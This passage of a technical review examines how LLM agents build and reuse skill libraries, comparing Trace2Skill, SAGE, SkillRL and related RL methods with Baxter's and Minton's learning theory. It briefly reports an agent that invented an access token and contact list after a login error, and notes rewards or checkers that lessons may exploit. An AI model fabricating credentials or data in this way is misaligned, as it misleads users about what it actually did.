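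The paper is less clear about isolated edits. It describes the merge as discarding them, but the prompt it prints tells the model to keep every unique edit. In the run with 323 patches, rare lessons, such as one about reading a cell's colour, went into 13 reference files that the agent opens only when it needs them.

### Gains, losses and table questions

The experiment used two versions of the Qwen3.5 model, with 122 and 35 billion parameters. Each wrote skills from its own trajectories, then used both its own skills and the other's. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over three runs, with skills that draw on both failures and successes. The last two columns are for WikiTableQuestions, which supplied none of the trajectories. It is a set of questions about Wikipedia tables that Ni and colleagues converted into spreadsheets.

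| Skill in use | Spreadsheets, 122B | Spreadsheets, 35B | Table questions, 122B | Table questions, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 13.3 |
| Anthropic's | 48.3 | 9.7 | 74.7 | 9.0 |
| Anthropic's, revised by 122B | 69.8 | 30.8 | 79.2 | 15.7 |
| Anthropic's, revised by 35B | 55.0 | 29.7 | 77.3 | 51.2 |
| Model's draft | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 |
| Draft, revised by 122B | 40.2 | 35.7 | 56.1 | 49.8 |
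| Draft, revised by 35B | 34.5 | 24.5 | 54.6 | 38.1 |

Anthropic's skill helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, which solved about half as many problems with it as without. After revision, the skill helped both models. Every revised skill in the table outperformed its starting point, though some of the gains are uncertain. For example, the larger model gained 6.7 points on spreadsheets from the smaller model's revision of Anthropic's skill, but the standard deviation of that gain across runs was 9 points.

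Other versions lowered scores. When the larger model revised Anthropic's skill using only its successes, its score on table questions fell by 10.4 points. On another spreadsheet measure, which counts individual sub-problems, the larger model scored 4.6 to 7.7 points lower with the smaller model's revisions of the draft than with the draft itself.

The paper's headline result is a gain of 57.65 points on table questions, from 23.7 to 81.4 percent, when the larger model used a skill that the smaller model had built from a weak draft and its own failures. The skill did transfer to a different kind of task, but the low starting point makes the transfer look bigger than it is. Anthropic's skill alone took the same model to 74.7 percent. A model that scores only 23.7 percent without a skill is probably struggling more with the spreadsheet tools than with the tables, and both tasks use the same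 tools.

### What the merge adds

Merging in parallel is fast. Ni and colleagues compared it with editing the skill step by step, using only the failures and starting from Anthropic's skill each time.

| How the skill was revised | Time to write it | Spreadsheets, 122B | Spreadsheets, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches merged in parallel | about 3 minutes | 65.8 | 27.0 |
| After every four trajectories | about 15 minutes | 59.0 | 26.2 |
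| After every trajectory | about 60 minutes | 61.8 | 26.0 |

With about 70 failures to learn from, editing after every trajectory takes about 70 steps, one after another. The parallel method runs all the analysts at once, followed by two rounds of merging. Its quality was at least as good on this measure, although the smaller model did slightly better with one-at-a-time editing on two others.

With the larger model, the merged skill also outscored a system that stored separate lessons from the same trajectories and retrieved the closest one for each problem, 69.8 percent to 56.0 percent. A single retrieved lesson is not much help when a spreadsheet problem requires several precautions at once.

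Merging the patches also makes it possible to count how many propose the same edit. A quirk that affects one workbook in a hundred should turn up about twice in 200 problems. Advice on making structural changes safely, such as deleting rows from the bottom up so that the remaining row numbers stay valid, appeared in 53 of the 323 patches. Each analyst saw only its own trajectory, so an edit that many of them propose is probably about spreadsheets in general rather than one unusual file. An agent that revises its skill after every trial has no such count and must decide whether to generalise from a single case.

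This reasoning depends on the trajectories being independent, but they are only partly independent. They share a model, a starting skill and a set of tools, so a recurring edit could reflect a habit of the model or a feature of the test. The most common lesson, in 55 percent of patches, was to recalculate after writing formulas and check the results. Without that step, the benchmark's checker finds empty cells and marks the problem as failed. Excel would usually fill in those cells when someone opened the file, so the lesson is partly about the checker. Habits of one model are less of a worry, because GPT-5.5 and Gemma-4 also did better with skills that the Qwen models had written.

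Counting also favours common problems over important ones. The Oslo office can't file its costs without the rule about the travel form's subtotal row. But even if the form were among the 200 problems, that rule would come from a single trajectory and end up in a reference file at best.

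## Training a model to write and use skills with reinforcement learning

Voyager, ASI and Trace2Skill all prompt a frozen model to write reusable procedures or use the ones it has, so their results depend on how well the model follows instructions. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, tested this approach on AppWorld with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The model completed 30.7 percent of tasks with a library of functions it had written itself, and 34.7 percent with an empty library. Each figure varies by about three points between runs, so the difference may be noise. The library saved the model about three steps per task but didn't help it complete more tasks.

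In one of their examples of failure, the agent had to text any of a user's parents and siblings who had no account with the payment app Venmo. It wrote a function for logging in to the phone app, got an error about invalid credentials, and then made up an access token and a list of contacts. The login function still went into the library. The next task differed only in the recipients and the wording of the message. The agent called the stored function, wrote a replacement called `phone_login_corrected`, and failed again.

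Reinforcement learning can train a model both to write functions worth keeping and to call the right ones later. But the model's weights then change along with the library, so it is harder to tell whether an improvement came from the weights or the library.

### GRPO

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in trials that earned a high reward. SAGE, SkillRL and most of their successors use a version called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and a verifier gives each trial *i* a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each trial from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards:

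*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Suppose two of the eight trials succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The next update makes all the text the model produced in the successful trials a little more likely, and all the text from the failures a little less likely, in proportion to the advantages. GRPO limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

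If all eight trials succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. GRPO therefore needs tasks the model can solve some of the time, much as Voyager needed a curriculum of tasks it could almost do.

Skills pose a further problem because GRPO normally scores each task separately. Writing a general function takes more effort than solving only the current task, and the extra effort helps only in a later task. Ordinary GRPO cannot credit the function for success in that later task.

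### SAGE's two-task chains

SAGE, developed by Wang, Yan and colleagues, trains on pairs of similar tasks so that it can give this credit. AppWorld suits this approach because its 750 tasks come in 250 scenarios of three. The tasks in a scenario have similar, sometimes identical, instructions but belong to different simulated users with different data, so they are closer to three instances of one task than to three different tasks.

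The agent starts the first task of a pair with an empty library. ASI extracts skills from a finished trajectory, but a SAGE agent writes them as it works. For example, it defines a function that looks up a user's Spotify password and logs in, and calls it immediately. If the function runs without an error, it is added to the library, even if the agent later fails the task. The agent then attempts the second task with these functions available.

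After each task, a program checks the final state of the apps and gives a reward *r* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the agent solved the task completely. SAGE adds a bonus for reuse:

*R*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × *u*

*R*<sub>2</sub> = *r*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> × *u*

*s*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the agent solved the first task completely and 0 otherwise, and *s*<sub>2</sub> is defined the same way for the second task. *u* is 1 if the agent used a skill from the first task in the second. The next table shows four cases, assuming that a failed task earns no partial credit.

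| First task | Second task | Skill reused | *R*<sub>1</sub> | *R*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Solved | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Solved | Solved | No | 1 | 1 |
| Failed | Solved | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Solved | Failed | Yes | 1 | 0 |

SAGE runs each pair of tasks eight times and calculates advantages separately for the first and second tasks, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight runs solve both tasks but only four reuse a skill, the mean reward is 1.5, so the runs with reuse get an advantage of 0.5 and the others get −0.5. The model would learn nothing from these runs under ordinary GRPO, but SAGE still pushes it towards writing functions it will reuse.

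The bonus rewards the agent for using a skill even if it didn't need the skill. Calling a stored login function earns the same bonus as calling a function that completes most of the task, and SAGE doesn't check whether the agent would have solved the second task without the skill. The prompt partly guards against trivial skills by requiring functions to have several processing steps.

Wang, Yan and colleagues also trained the agent on chains of all three tasks in a scenario. It solved 54.8 percent of scenarios completely, compared with 60.7 percent after training on pairs. They suggest that the agent writes most of its skills in the first task, so the later tasks mainly reward using them. The agent's libraries also diverge as a chain gets longer, so GRPO compares trials that started with different libraries.

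### What SAGE learned on AppWorld

The untrained model wrote functions too poorly for reinforcement learning to work well on its own. SAGE completed only 40.7 percent of tasks when it started directly from that model. Wang, Yan and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model to imitate 1,129 successful examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. They then trained it on pairs from 24 scenarios and kept the version from the 75th update. Reaching that update took 28,800 trials, at 384 per update, compared with the roughly 200 trajectories that Trace2Skill uses for a domain.

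The table shows results on AppWorld's normal test set, averaged over three runs. The agent works through each scenario's three tasks in order and keeps its functions from one task to the next.

| | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three solved | Steps | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
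| Fine-tuning only, with library | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE, library emptied | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |

The paper's abstract compares SAGE with the GRPO agent in the first row and reports 8.9 points more completed scenarios, 26 percent fewer steps and 59 percent fewer tokens. But unlike SAGE, that agent was not fine-tuned on Claude's examples. The GRPO agent in the second row, which comes from an appendix, had the same fine-tuning and writes even fewer tokens than SAGE. The token savings therefore come from imitating Claude, which evidently works more concisely, rather than from reusing skills. SAGE is still more accurate than the fine-tuned GRPO agent.

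The last row shows that the trained agent solved almost as many tasks without its library as with it. SAGE's success rate was 5.9 points higher than the fine-tuned GRPO agent's, and 5.3 points of that gain remained after Wang, Yan and colleagues emptied the library. Most of the extra accuracy on single tasks therefore comes from the model's weights. Training on pairs may have taught the model to write more careful functions, although SAGE also trained on 384 trials per update, compared with 288 for the original GRPO baseline.

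The library matters more for solving whole scenarios, where it accounts for 5.9 of the 9.5 points gained over the same control. An agent that solves 72 percent of tasks would complete all three tasks in about 37 percent of scenarios if its successes were independent. The real figure is higher because tasks in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, and reusing the same function strengthens this tendency. The library thus makes the agent more consistent within a scenario without making it succeed at many more individual tasks. The test set has only 56 scenarios, so the 5.9 points amount to about three scenarios.

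The library also saved the trained SAGE agent about four steps per task. This figure applies to an agent that has already learned to work SAGE's way, which seems to be slow without a library. The fine-tuned GRPO agent, which never had a library, needed 12.8 steps, only 0.7 more than SAGE with its library. The saving is easy to see in a good case such as the Venmo messages, where the SAGE agent wrote five functions during the first task and solved the second mainly by calling them.

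AppWorld's harder test set includes apps that were absent from training. SAGE solved 50.1 percent of these tasks and GRPO without fine-tuning solved 40.7 percent. Wang, Yan and colleagues didn't repeat the emptied-library test on this set, although stored experience might be expected to help most with unfamiliar apps.

### Finding the right skill, and rewarding its use

In the main results, the agent gets labels that group tasks by scenario, and it gets only the functions from the current task's scenario. A real user wouldn't supply these labels, so Wang, Yan and colleagues tested three ways of retrieving skills without them.

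| How the agent finds skills | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three solved | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario labels | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| Earlier task with similar wording | 72.0% | 60.1% | 12.7 |
| Earlier task with similar meaning | 69.6% | 59.5% | 11.8 |
| Functions that resemble the request | 66.3% | 56.0% | 14.5 |

Matching the wording works almost perfectly because tasks in a scenario use nearly the same sentences. Requests outside a benchmark may vary more. Matching by meaning also brings in functions from other scenarios, which makes the agent slightly faster but no more accurate. Searching for the functions themselves works worst, and the agent's success rate is then five percentage points lower than with no library.

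The reward design matters too. With no bonus for reuse, SAGE solved 69.8 percent of tasks and 55.4 percent of scenarios. A third version gave a bonus whenever the agent solved both tasks, whether or not it reused a skill, and scored 67.9 and 56.6 percent. This version used skills less than the one without a bonus. When the agent solves both tasks early in training, it usually does so without reusing a skill, so the bonus probably reinforced working without the library.

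### SkillRL and its teacher

*SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger model write the skills. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempts tasks, and the teacher, OpenAI's o3, reads the trajectories. The teacher extracts strategies from successes and identifies from failures where the agent went wrong, what it should have done and how to avoid the mistake in future. Each skill is a short text with a name, a principle and a condition for using it.

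The main tests use ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks such as heating a plate and putting it in a cabinet. General skills apply to every task and always appear in the prompt. One of them, "Systematic Exploration", is to search every plausible place once before returning to any. Task-specific skills each cover one kind of task. For tasks with two objects, for example, the agent should secure the first before looking for the second. SkillRL retrieves up to six task-specific skills by comparing their text with the task description.

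Before reinforcement learning begins, o3 also writes 7,500 example trajectories for ALFWorld that show how to apply the skills, and Xia and colleagues fine-tune the agent on them. The agent then trains with GRPO. After every five training steps, SkillRL tests it on validation tasks. If its success rate on some type of task is below 40 percent, o3 reads a sample of the failures and proposes up to three new skills. Over 150 steps, the library grows from 55 skills to 100, most of them task-specific. Without this growth, the agent's success rate is 84.4 percent instead of 89.9 percent.

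GRPO without skills reached 77.6 percent, 12.3 points below SkillRL. Xia and colleagues call this difference "directly attributable to our skill-augmentation mechanism". Their results don't support that, because the GRPO agent also had no teacher and no example trajectories. When they removed the fine-tuning but kept the skills, SkillRL reached only 65.2 percent, less than GRPO. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to fine-tune the agent on o3's examples and then train it without skills, as Wang, Yan and colleagues did for SAGE. The GRPO figure also comes from another paper, so small differences in the set-up may contribute to the gap.

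The teacher's ability matters a lot. When the 7B model wrote its own skills and examples, SkillRL reached 42.5 percent, which is better than the untrained model's 14.8 percent but far below GRPO without a library. Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model, improved from 71.2 to 88.5 percent as its own teacher and to 91.4 percent with o3 as the teacher. A strong model can therefore learn from its own skills, although this experiment also lacks a version trained without skills.

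Better training can produce similar gains without a library. In the comparison table of *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GiGPO reached 90.8 percent on ALFWorld with the same 7B model and no skills, slightly more than SkillRL. GiGPO refines GRPO by giving credit to individual steps as well as whole trials. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reran SkillRL with a 4B model and a different teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro. SkillRL reached about 73 percent, while GRPO with the same model reached 79.7. SkillRL may depend on its particular model and teacher, but skills don't guarantee an improvement over plain GRPO.

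### Choosing, writing and calling skills

SkillRL trains the agent to follow skills but not to find or write them. Skill1 trains one model to do all three, without a teacher. For each task, the model writes a search query, ranks the five skills the search returns and follows the top one. It then writes a new skill based on the trajectory. If the model solved the task, the new skill enters the library, which holds up to 5,000 skills.

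All of Skill1's rewards come from the outcome of the task. Each skill has a utility score, which is the running average of the outcomes of the trials in which the search returned it. The model is rewarded for ranking skills in order of utility. For writing a new skill, the reward is the outcome minus the highest utility among the five candidates, so a success earns 0.1 when the best candidate has a utility of 0.9 and 0.7 when it has a utility of 0.3. This encourages the model to write skills for tasks that the library handles poorly.

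The agent writes the skill after it has succeeded or failed at the task, so a vague skill gets the same reward as a precise one written from the same trajectory. Shi, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal reward would measure how much the new skill helps later, and they use this reward as an approximation.

Even so, Skill1 reached 97.5 percent on ALFWorld. One of its skills, which the agent used 593 times, records that a stove burner failed to heat a plate and a microwave worked. The agent learned this from a task that ended with the plate in a fridge, and applied it when the plate had to go in a cabinet. The task description doesn't indicate that the burner won't work, so an agent without the skill may waste steps finding out.

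SkillRise does use later results to judge what the model writes. It gives the agent three tasks of the same type, ordered from simple to difficult. After each of the first two, the agent rewrites a single text document of skills, which is all that carries over to the next task. There is no retrieval and no teacher. The reward for solving a task is its own outcome, while the reward for rewriting the document depends on the tasks that follow:

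reward for the first rewrite = 0.6 × *r*<sub>2</sub> + 0.36 × *r*<sub>3</sub>

A document that helps the agent solve both remaining tasks therefore earns 0.96, and one that helps with neither earns nothing. As in SAGE, the agent might have solved those tasks without the document, but comparing eight attempts at the same sequence partly corrects for this. If every attempt succeeds regardless of what the document contains, none gets an advantage.

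With a 4B model, SkillRise reached 85.9 percent on ALFWorld, compared with 83.6 for GiGPO and 79.7 for GRPO. Lu and colleagues then divided 128 test tasks into sequences of related tasks and let the agent attempt each task once. Its success rate rose from 83.6 percent with sequences of two to 87.5 percent with sequences of six, while agents trained by other methods showed no sustained improvement. This rise is consistent with the document improving with experience, but it is a difference of only five tasks. In the main test, the agent apparently started each task with an empty document, yet its 85.9 percent falls between those two figures. Lu and colleagues attribute the main result to routines that the model absorbed into its weights.

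*SkillForge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent receives skills. SkillRL puts the full text of every retrieved skill in the prompt, so nobody can tell which ones the agent followed. A SkillForge agent sees only titles and one-line summaries, and has to call a skill by name to read the rest. The call is part of the text the model produces, so GRPO can make useful calls more likely.

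The calls also provide a record of how each skill performs. SkillForge gives a high score to skills that the agent has called often with little success. A language model reviews these skills first and decides whether to rewrite them. For example, one skill for AppWorld at first contained only an instruction to get a valid access token before using a protected function. After several revisions, it also covered verifying the credentials.

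With a 4B model, SkillForge reached 87.9 percent on ALFWorld. It reached 79.3 percent with no skill library and 77.9 percent with skills in the prompt but no explicit calls to them. Adding skills to the prompt alone did not help this model, even after training.

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also revises skills that don't match the results. It adds conditions to each skill that specify when the skill applies and what the agent should be seen doing if it follows the skill. If a trajectory meets the conditions but the task fails, or the reverse, Skill-V revises them and keeps the revision only if it agrees with past outcomes at least as well as before. Its agent reached 95.3 percent on ALFWorld, with a smaller library than methods that only add skills.

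### Weights or library

Researchers have used several tests to measure different aspects of a library's contribution. Emptying the library after training shows how much the trained agent depends on it. Comparing that agent with one trained without a library shows whether the library helped overall, including during training. Giving a library to an untrained model shows how much the skills help on their own.

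The table collects the results. The SAGE rows are from AppWorld and the rest are from ALFWorld.

| Test | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, emptied after training, single tasks | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| SAGE, emptied after training, whole scenarios | 54.8% | 60.7% |
| Skill1, second agent trained without a library | 80.9% | 97.5% |
| SkillForge 4B, second agent trained without a library | 79.3% | 87.9% |
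| SkillForge's library in an untrained 30B model | 26.4% | 34.3% |

The last row shows that the skills achieve little by themselves. After training with SkillForge, the same 30B model reached 94.3 percent, so most of the improvement required changing the weights. The library could still have been important, because the untrained model may not have been able to use it. Yang and colleagues didn't test the trained 30B model without its skills.

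The library adds 16.6 points for Skill1 and 8.6 for SkillForge, but only 0.6 for SAGE on single tasks, partly because the tests differ. The comparison agents for Skill1 and SkillForge never had a library, whereas SAGE's had trained with one and kept what it learned in its weights. SAGE's advantage is 5.9 points over the fine-tuned GRPO agent, which never had a library. SAGE's agent also starts the first task of every pair with an empty library, so it does half of its training without stored skills. Skill1's gain may overstate the value of its library, because its comparison agent scored 80.9 percent, while GiGPO reached 90.8 percent without skills. A better training method can therefore provide some of the same gain.

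The environments also differ in how easily an agent can work out what it doesn't have stored. A SAGE agent without a stored function can look up the app's documentation and write the function again, which takes more steps but doesn't necessarily make it fail the task. An ALFWorld agent has to discover the environment's quirks, such as the stove burner that doesn't heat a plate, by trial and error within a limited number of steps. A library should improve accuracy more when the agent can't easily rediscover what the library contains, although no one has tested this explanation directly.

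The balance can also shift during training. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures it for each skill with a method called TrackRL. GRPO already runs several trials of the same task, so TrackRL randomly includes each retrieved skill in some trials and leaves it out of others. If three of four trials succeed with the skill and one of four without it, the estimated benefit is 50 percentage points. TrackRL averages these estimates over many tasks and gives recent ones more weight. Unlike SAGE's bonus, this measures whether the agent needed the skill. It also avoids crediting a useless skill for the benefit of other skills in the same prompt.

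A skill with no measurable benefit may be useless, or the model may have learned to do without it. TrackRL distinguishes these cases using the trials without the skill. If the agent usually succeeds in them, and does at least as well as it normally does on that type of task without skills, TrackRL retires the skill. If the evidence shows that a skill is harmful, TrackRL removes it permanently. It keeps new skills until it has enough evidence to judge them. On ALFWorld and AppWorld, the resulting agents outperformed SkillRL both with and without their skill libraries.

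## Why experience from other tasks can help

All the libraries described so far are built on the assumption that what an agent learns on one task will help with another. There are four reasons to expect this: tasks may share steps, simple skills may combine into harder ones, a discovery that takes a lot of work may need to be made only once, and combining results from many tasks may cancel out luck. Each reason depends on a different condition, and a set of tasks can meet one without meeting the others.

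### Shared steps

Filling in the travel form and preparing a sales report both involve inserting rows, recalculating and saving. An agent that has learned to do these properly can use its later trials to learn the parts that differ. In *SkillAny* (2026), which builds skills for web agents, an agent running on GPT-4.1 called a stored skill in an average of 56 percent of its steps on a shopping site and 31 percent on a code-hosting site, even counting the early tasks when its library was empty. Tasks on one website evidently overlap a lot, although an agent can call a skill without gaining anything from it.

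A way of working carries over between tasks more often than a fact does. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared pairs of trajectories to see what skills contributed. The skill gave the agent a stable procedure to follow in 65.7 percent of cases and supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5 percent. This favours pooling experience across tasks, because a sound order of work is more likely to apply throughout an office's work than the position of one form's subtotal row.

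A skill for a shared step helps only if the agent gets that step wrong, or does it slowly, without the skill. Every task on a site may start with a login, but a login skill is worth little to an agent that already logs in correctly.

### Harder skills from simpler ones

Long tasks are difficult partly because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. With three choices at each of ten steps, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, sequences. A planning program with no information about which actions are promising may have to examine all of them (Francis and Ram, 1994, *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*).

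If the program also has 20 skills that each carry out five steps, and two of them in a row solve the task, it has to make only two decisions. Each is among 23 options, so there are 23<sup>2</sup>, or 529, sequences to examine. STRIPS's macro actions work this way, and so does Voyager's `smeltFiveRawIron` when a later program calls it. But with 300 skills the count rises to 303<sup>2</sup>, or 91,809, which is more than with no skills. A language model doesn't search blindly, so these numbers exaggerate both the benefit and the harm.

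An agent can combine skills reliably only if each skill rarely fails and leaves the world in a state where the next one can start. If five skills each succeed 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, a sequence of all five succeeds only 59 percent of the time.

### Paying for a discovery once

Some knowledge is hard to discover but easy to use. For example, Skill1's agent had to learn only once that a stove burner was useless, and could then avoid that burner in later tasks.

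A large pool of experience is also more likely to include rare problems. If a fault affects 5 percent of instances, an agent has about a 19 percent chance of encountering it in four trials and is almost certain to encounter it in 200. An agent that has only attempted the March and April travel forms may never have seen a receipt in a foreign currency.

This argument holds only if the discovery stays true and would be hard to make again. SAGE's agent could rewrite a missing function, which may be why it needed its library so little on single tasks. The discovery must also be useful often enough to justify the trials that produced it.

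### Averaging out luck

A trial's outcome depends partly on chance, because the model generates text with some randomness and some folders of receipts are messier than others. Suppose an agent has a procedure for inserting rows and needs to know how often the procedure works on the travel form. It could run *k* trials on that form, or it could average the results of *k* trials on each of 50 other spreadsheet tasks. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

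A trial that either passes or fails has a variance of 0.25 if the procedure works half the time. The mean squared error of an estimate is the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the true success rate. For the two estimates it is:

this task alone: 0.25 / *k*

the other 50 tasks: *d*<sup>2</sup> + 0.25 / (50*k*)

Here *d* is the gap between the procedure's true success rate on the travel form and its true average rate on the other tasks. More trials reduce the variance but not the gap, which statisticians call bias.

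| Trials per task | Error, this task alone | Error, other 50 tasks | Pool is better if the gap is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | *d*<sup>2</sup> + 0.00125 | about 25 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | *d*<sup>2</sup> + 0.00005 | about 5 points |

With four trials, the pool can differ a lot from the travel form and still give the better estimate, because four trials are weak evidence. A procedure that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all four or failing all four. With 100 trials, the pool gives the better estimate only if it matches the form closely.

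Most of the advantage comes from the first few tasks. With four trials each, five other tasks already give a better estimate than the form's own trials up to a gap of 22 points, and an unlimited number of tasks would only raise this to 25. Averaging therefore requires similar tasks, but not many of them. However, the agent doesn't know the gap in advance, and four trials on the form are too few to measure it. The comparison also favors the pool by setting 200 trials against four, which is fair only if someone has already run the 200 for another purpose.

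A more serious limit is that the calculation treats each trial as a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. Agents usually learn far more. When the travel form fails its check, the error message might give the expected total, the actual total and the cell where they differ. Suppose 64 different mistakes could explain a wrong total. An agent that sees only pass or fail and tries one fix per trial needs about 32 trials on average. Even if each test ruled out half the remaining explanations, the agent would need six. With a message that names the subtotal cell, it might find the mistake after one.

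Trials on other tasks also return error messages, but those messages are about other templates. They add information to the pool, but the pool still differs from the travel form. Detailed feedback therefore gives more reason to run a few trials on the task itself.

### Baxter's bound

Machine learning has a formal version of the case for pooling. In *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 1995), Jonathan Baxter considered a learner that faces *n* related tasks and asked how many examples it needs of each. He showed that, apart from constant factors, this many are enough:

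examples per task = *a* + *b* / *n*

Learning one task takes *a* examples if the learner has already learned what the tasks have in common, and learning the common part takes *b* more. A learner with one task therefore needs *a* + *b* examples, whereas a learner with many tasks needs *a* for each but splits *b* among them. In Baxter's main case, the learner is a neural network in which all tasks share the early layers and each task has its own last layer. Then *b* depends on the number of weights in the shared layers, and *a* on the number in a task's own layer.

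Two invented cases show how much depends on the balance between *a* and *b*.

| | 1 task | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared (*a* = 10, *b* = 90) | 100 | 19 | 11.8 |
| Mostly specific (*a* = 90, *b* = 10) | 100 | 91 | 90.2 |

Baxter also ran a small experiment in which a network learned yes-or-no functions of ten binary digits, where the answer depended only on how many digits were ones. After 131 examples of a single function, the network had learned it perfectly, but its shared layers didn't distinguish between inputs with two, three and four ones, because the function didn't require it. With 13 functions and 31 examples of each, the shared layers separated all of these inputs. García-Carrasco and colleagues found a similar problem with compiled programs, where a single trajectory didn't show which parts of a request could vary.

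As Baxter acknowledged in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (1996), an upper bound on the examples a learner needs doesn't prove that pooling tasks saves any, because learning the tasks separately might also take fewer examples than the theory's upper bound. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) added a proof of a lower bound of the same form for networks with yes-or-no features. Baxter left out real-valued outputs, partly because one such example can in principle carry unlimited information. Error messages cause a similar problem for the coin-flip calculation, since one message can carry more information than a coin flip.

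The theory assumes that all tasks, including the new one, come from the same distribution, and it guarantees good results only on average. An average error of 5 percent still allows one task in ten to have an error of 50 percent. On the other hand, learners seem to need fewer tasks in practice than the theory requires. The required number grows with the size of the shared layers, but Baxter reports an earlier experiment in which features with several hundred thousand parameters, learned from 400 Japanese characters, also worked for about 2,600 new ones.

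Skills made of text and code fit the theorem only by analogy. Baxter's learner searches a fixed family of functions, whose complexity he can measure, for the one with the smallest error on its examples. A language model that writes a SKILL.md file does neither, and nobody can count the "weights" in a page of instructions. The model also starts with a lot of knowledge. In the 1996 paper, Baxter shows that pooling has no advantage for a learner that already knows the true distribution of tasks. By analogy, a model that knows how spreadsheets work has already covered much of *b*, and pooled trials can save only the remainder. In Trace2Skill, the remainder included the need to recalculate a workbook before the checker opened it.

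### Minton's utility rule

Baxter's bound covers the number of examples a learner needs, but not the time it takes to use what it has learned. Steven Minton ran into this problem in the 1980s while working on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for choosing its next step. At every step, the program had to check all its rules against the current state to see which applied. As rules accumulated, checking them could take more time than they saved in search, so learning sometimes made PRODIGY slower. Researchers called this the utility problem. *The General Utility Problem in Machine Learning* (Holder, 1990) describes a similar decline in performance in programs that learn from data.

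Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, had already stated the basic condition, which is that the total benefit of applying knowledge must exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. Minton's 1990 version gives each learned rule a score:

utility = average saving × frequency of use − cost of matching

The rule saves work only when it applies, but the program has to do the matching every time it checks. Suppose a skill's description takes up 100 tokens in every session, and each use of the skill saves 4,000 tokens after subtracting those spent reading its full instructions. If the agent uses the skill in one session out of 20, it saves an average of 100 tokens per session overall. If it uses the skill in one session out of 100, it spends an average of 60 extra tokens per session, even though the skill works each time.

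PRODIGY estimated these quantities as it worked and threw out rules that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's book on the program, it kept only about 20 percent of its rules and solved problems two to three times faster as a result. Zito-Wolf adds that useless rules could distort the estimates when they were credited with some of the savings that good rules had produced. TrackRL avoids this by randomly leaving skills out of some trials.

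How serious the problem is depends on how often a system searches its library. Francis and Ram compared planners like PRODIGY with case-based reasoning, in which a program retrieves one similar past solution and adapts it. Suppose learning cuts the number of states a program examines from 1,000 to 100. A planner that checks its rules at each of those 100 states breaks even if each check takes as much computation as examining nine states. A case-based program searches its library only once, so it breaks even if that search takes as much computation as examining 900 states. Most skill libraries are closer to case-based programs, because the agent retrieves skills once per task or once per round.

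A language model can use more tokens or time following a skill than finding it. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 182 cases in which an agent solved a task but used over twice as many tokens, or took over twice as long, as it did with a different skill or none. In 114 of them, the main cause was that the skill added unnecessary steps, most often more testing than the task required. In another 43, it was the length of the skill's main text.

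Current systems have revived Minton's approach in a looser form. *Selm* (2026) ranks skills by their relevance to the task and their past usefulness, and retires those with poor records. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) estimates how useful a skill will be before an agent uses it, based on the skill's description and the task's instructions. In all six comparisons, agents solved more tasks with the higher-scoring half of a library than with the lower-scoring half.

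### Right for most tasks, wrong for one

Pooled experience can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved. Dong, Gao and colleagues examined a case in which an agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP in a spreadsheet. With a skill drawn from pooled experience, the agent subtracted imports from exports and divided by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so its values were about 100 times too small. In another run without that skill, it multiplied by 100 and passed. Leaving a ratio as a fraction works in most workbooks because the spreadsheet can display 0.03 as 3%, but this task required the number 3.

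Pooling experience across tasks tends to preserve a rule that helps on most tasks but causes failure on one. If a rule raises an agent's success rate from 60 to 80 percent on 49 task templates and lowers it from 60 percent to zero on a fiftieth, the average still rises by 18.4 percentage points, so a system that selects rules by their average effect will keep it. Adding more templates similar to the 49 increases the average gain, but the agent keeps failing on the fiftieth. The harm comes from how that task differs from the others, and more trials on the others cannot reduce that difference.

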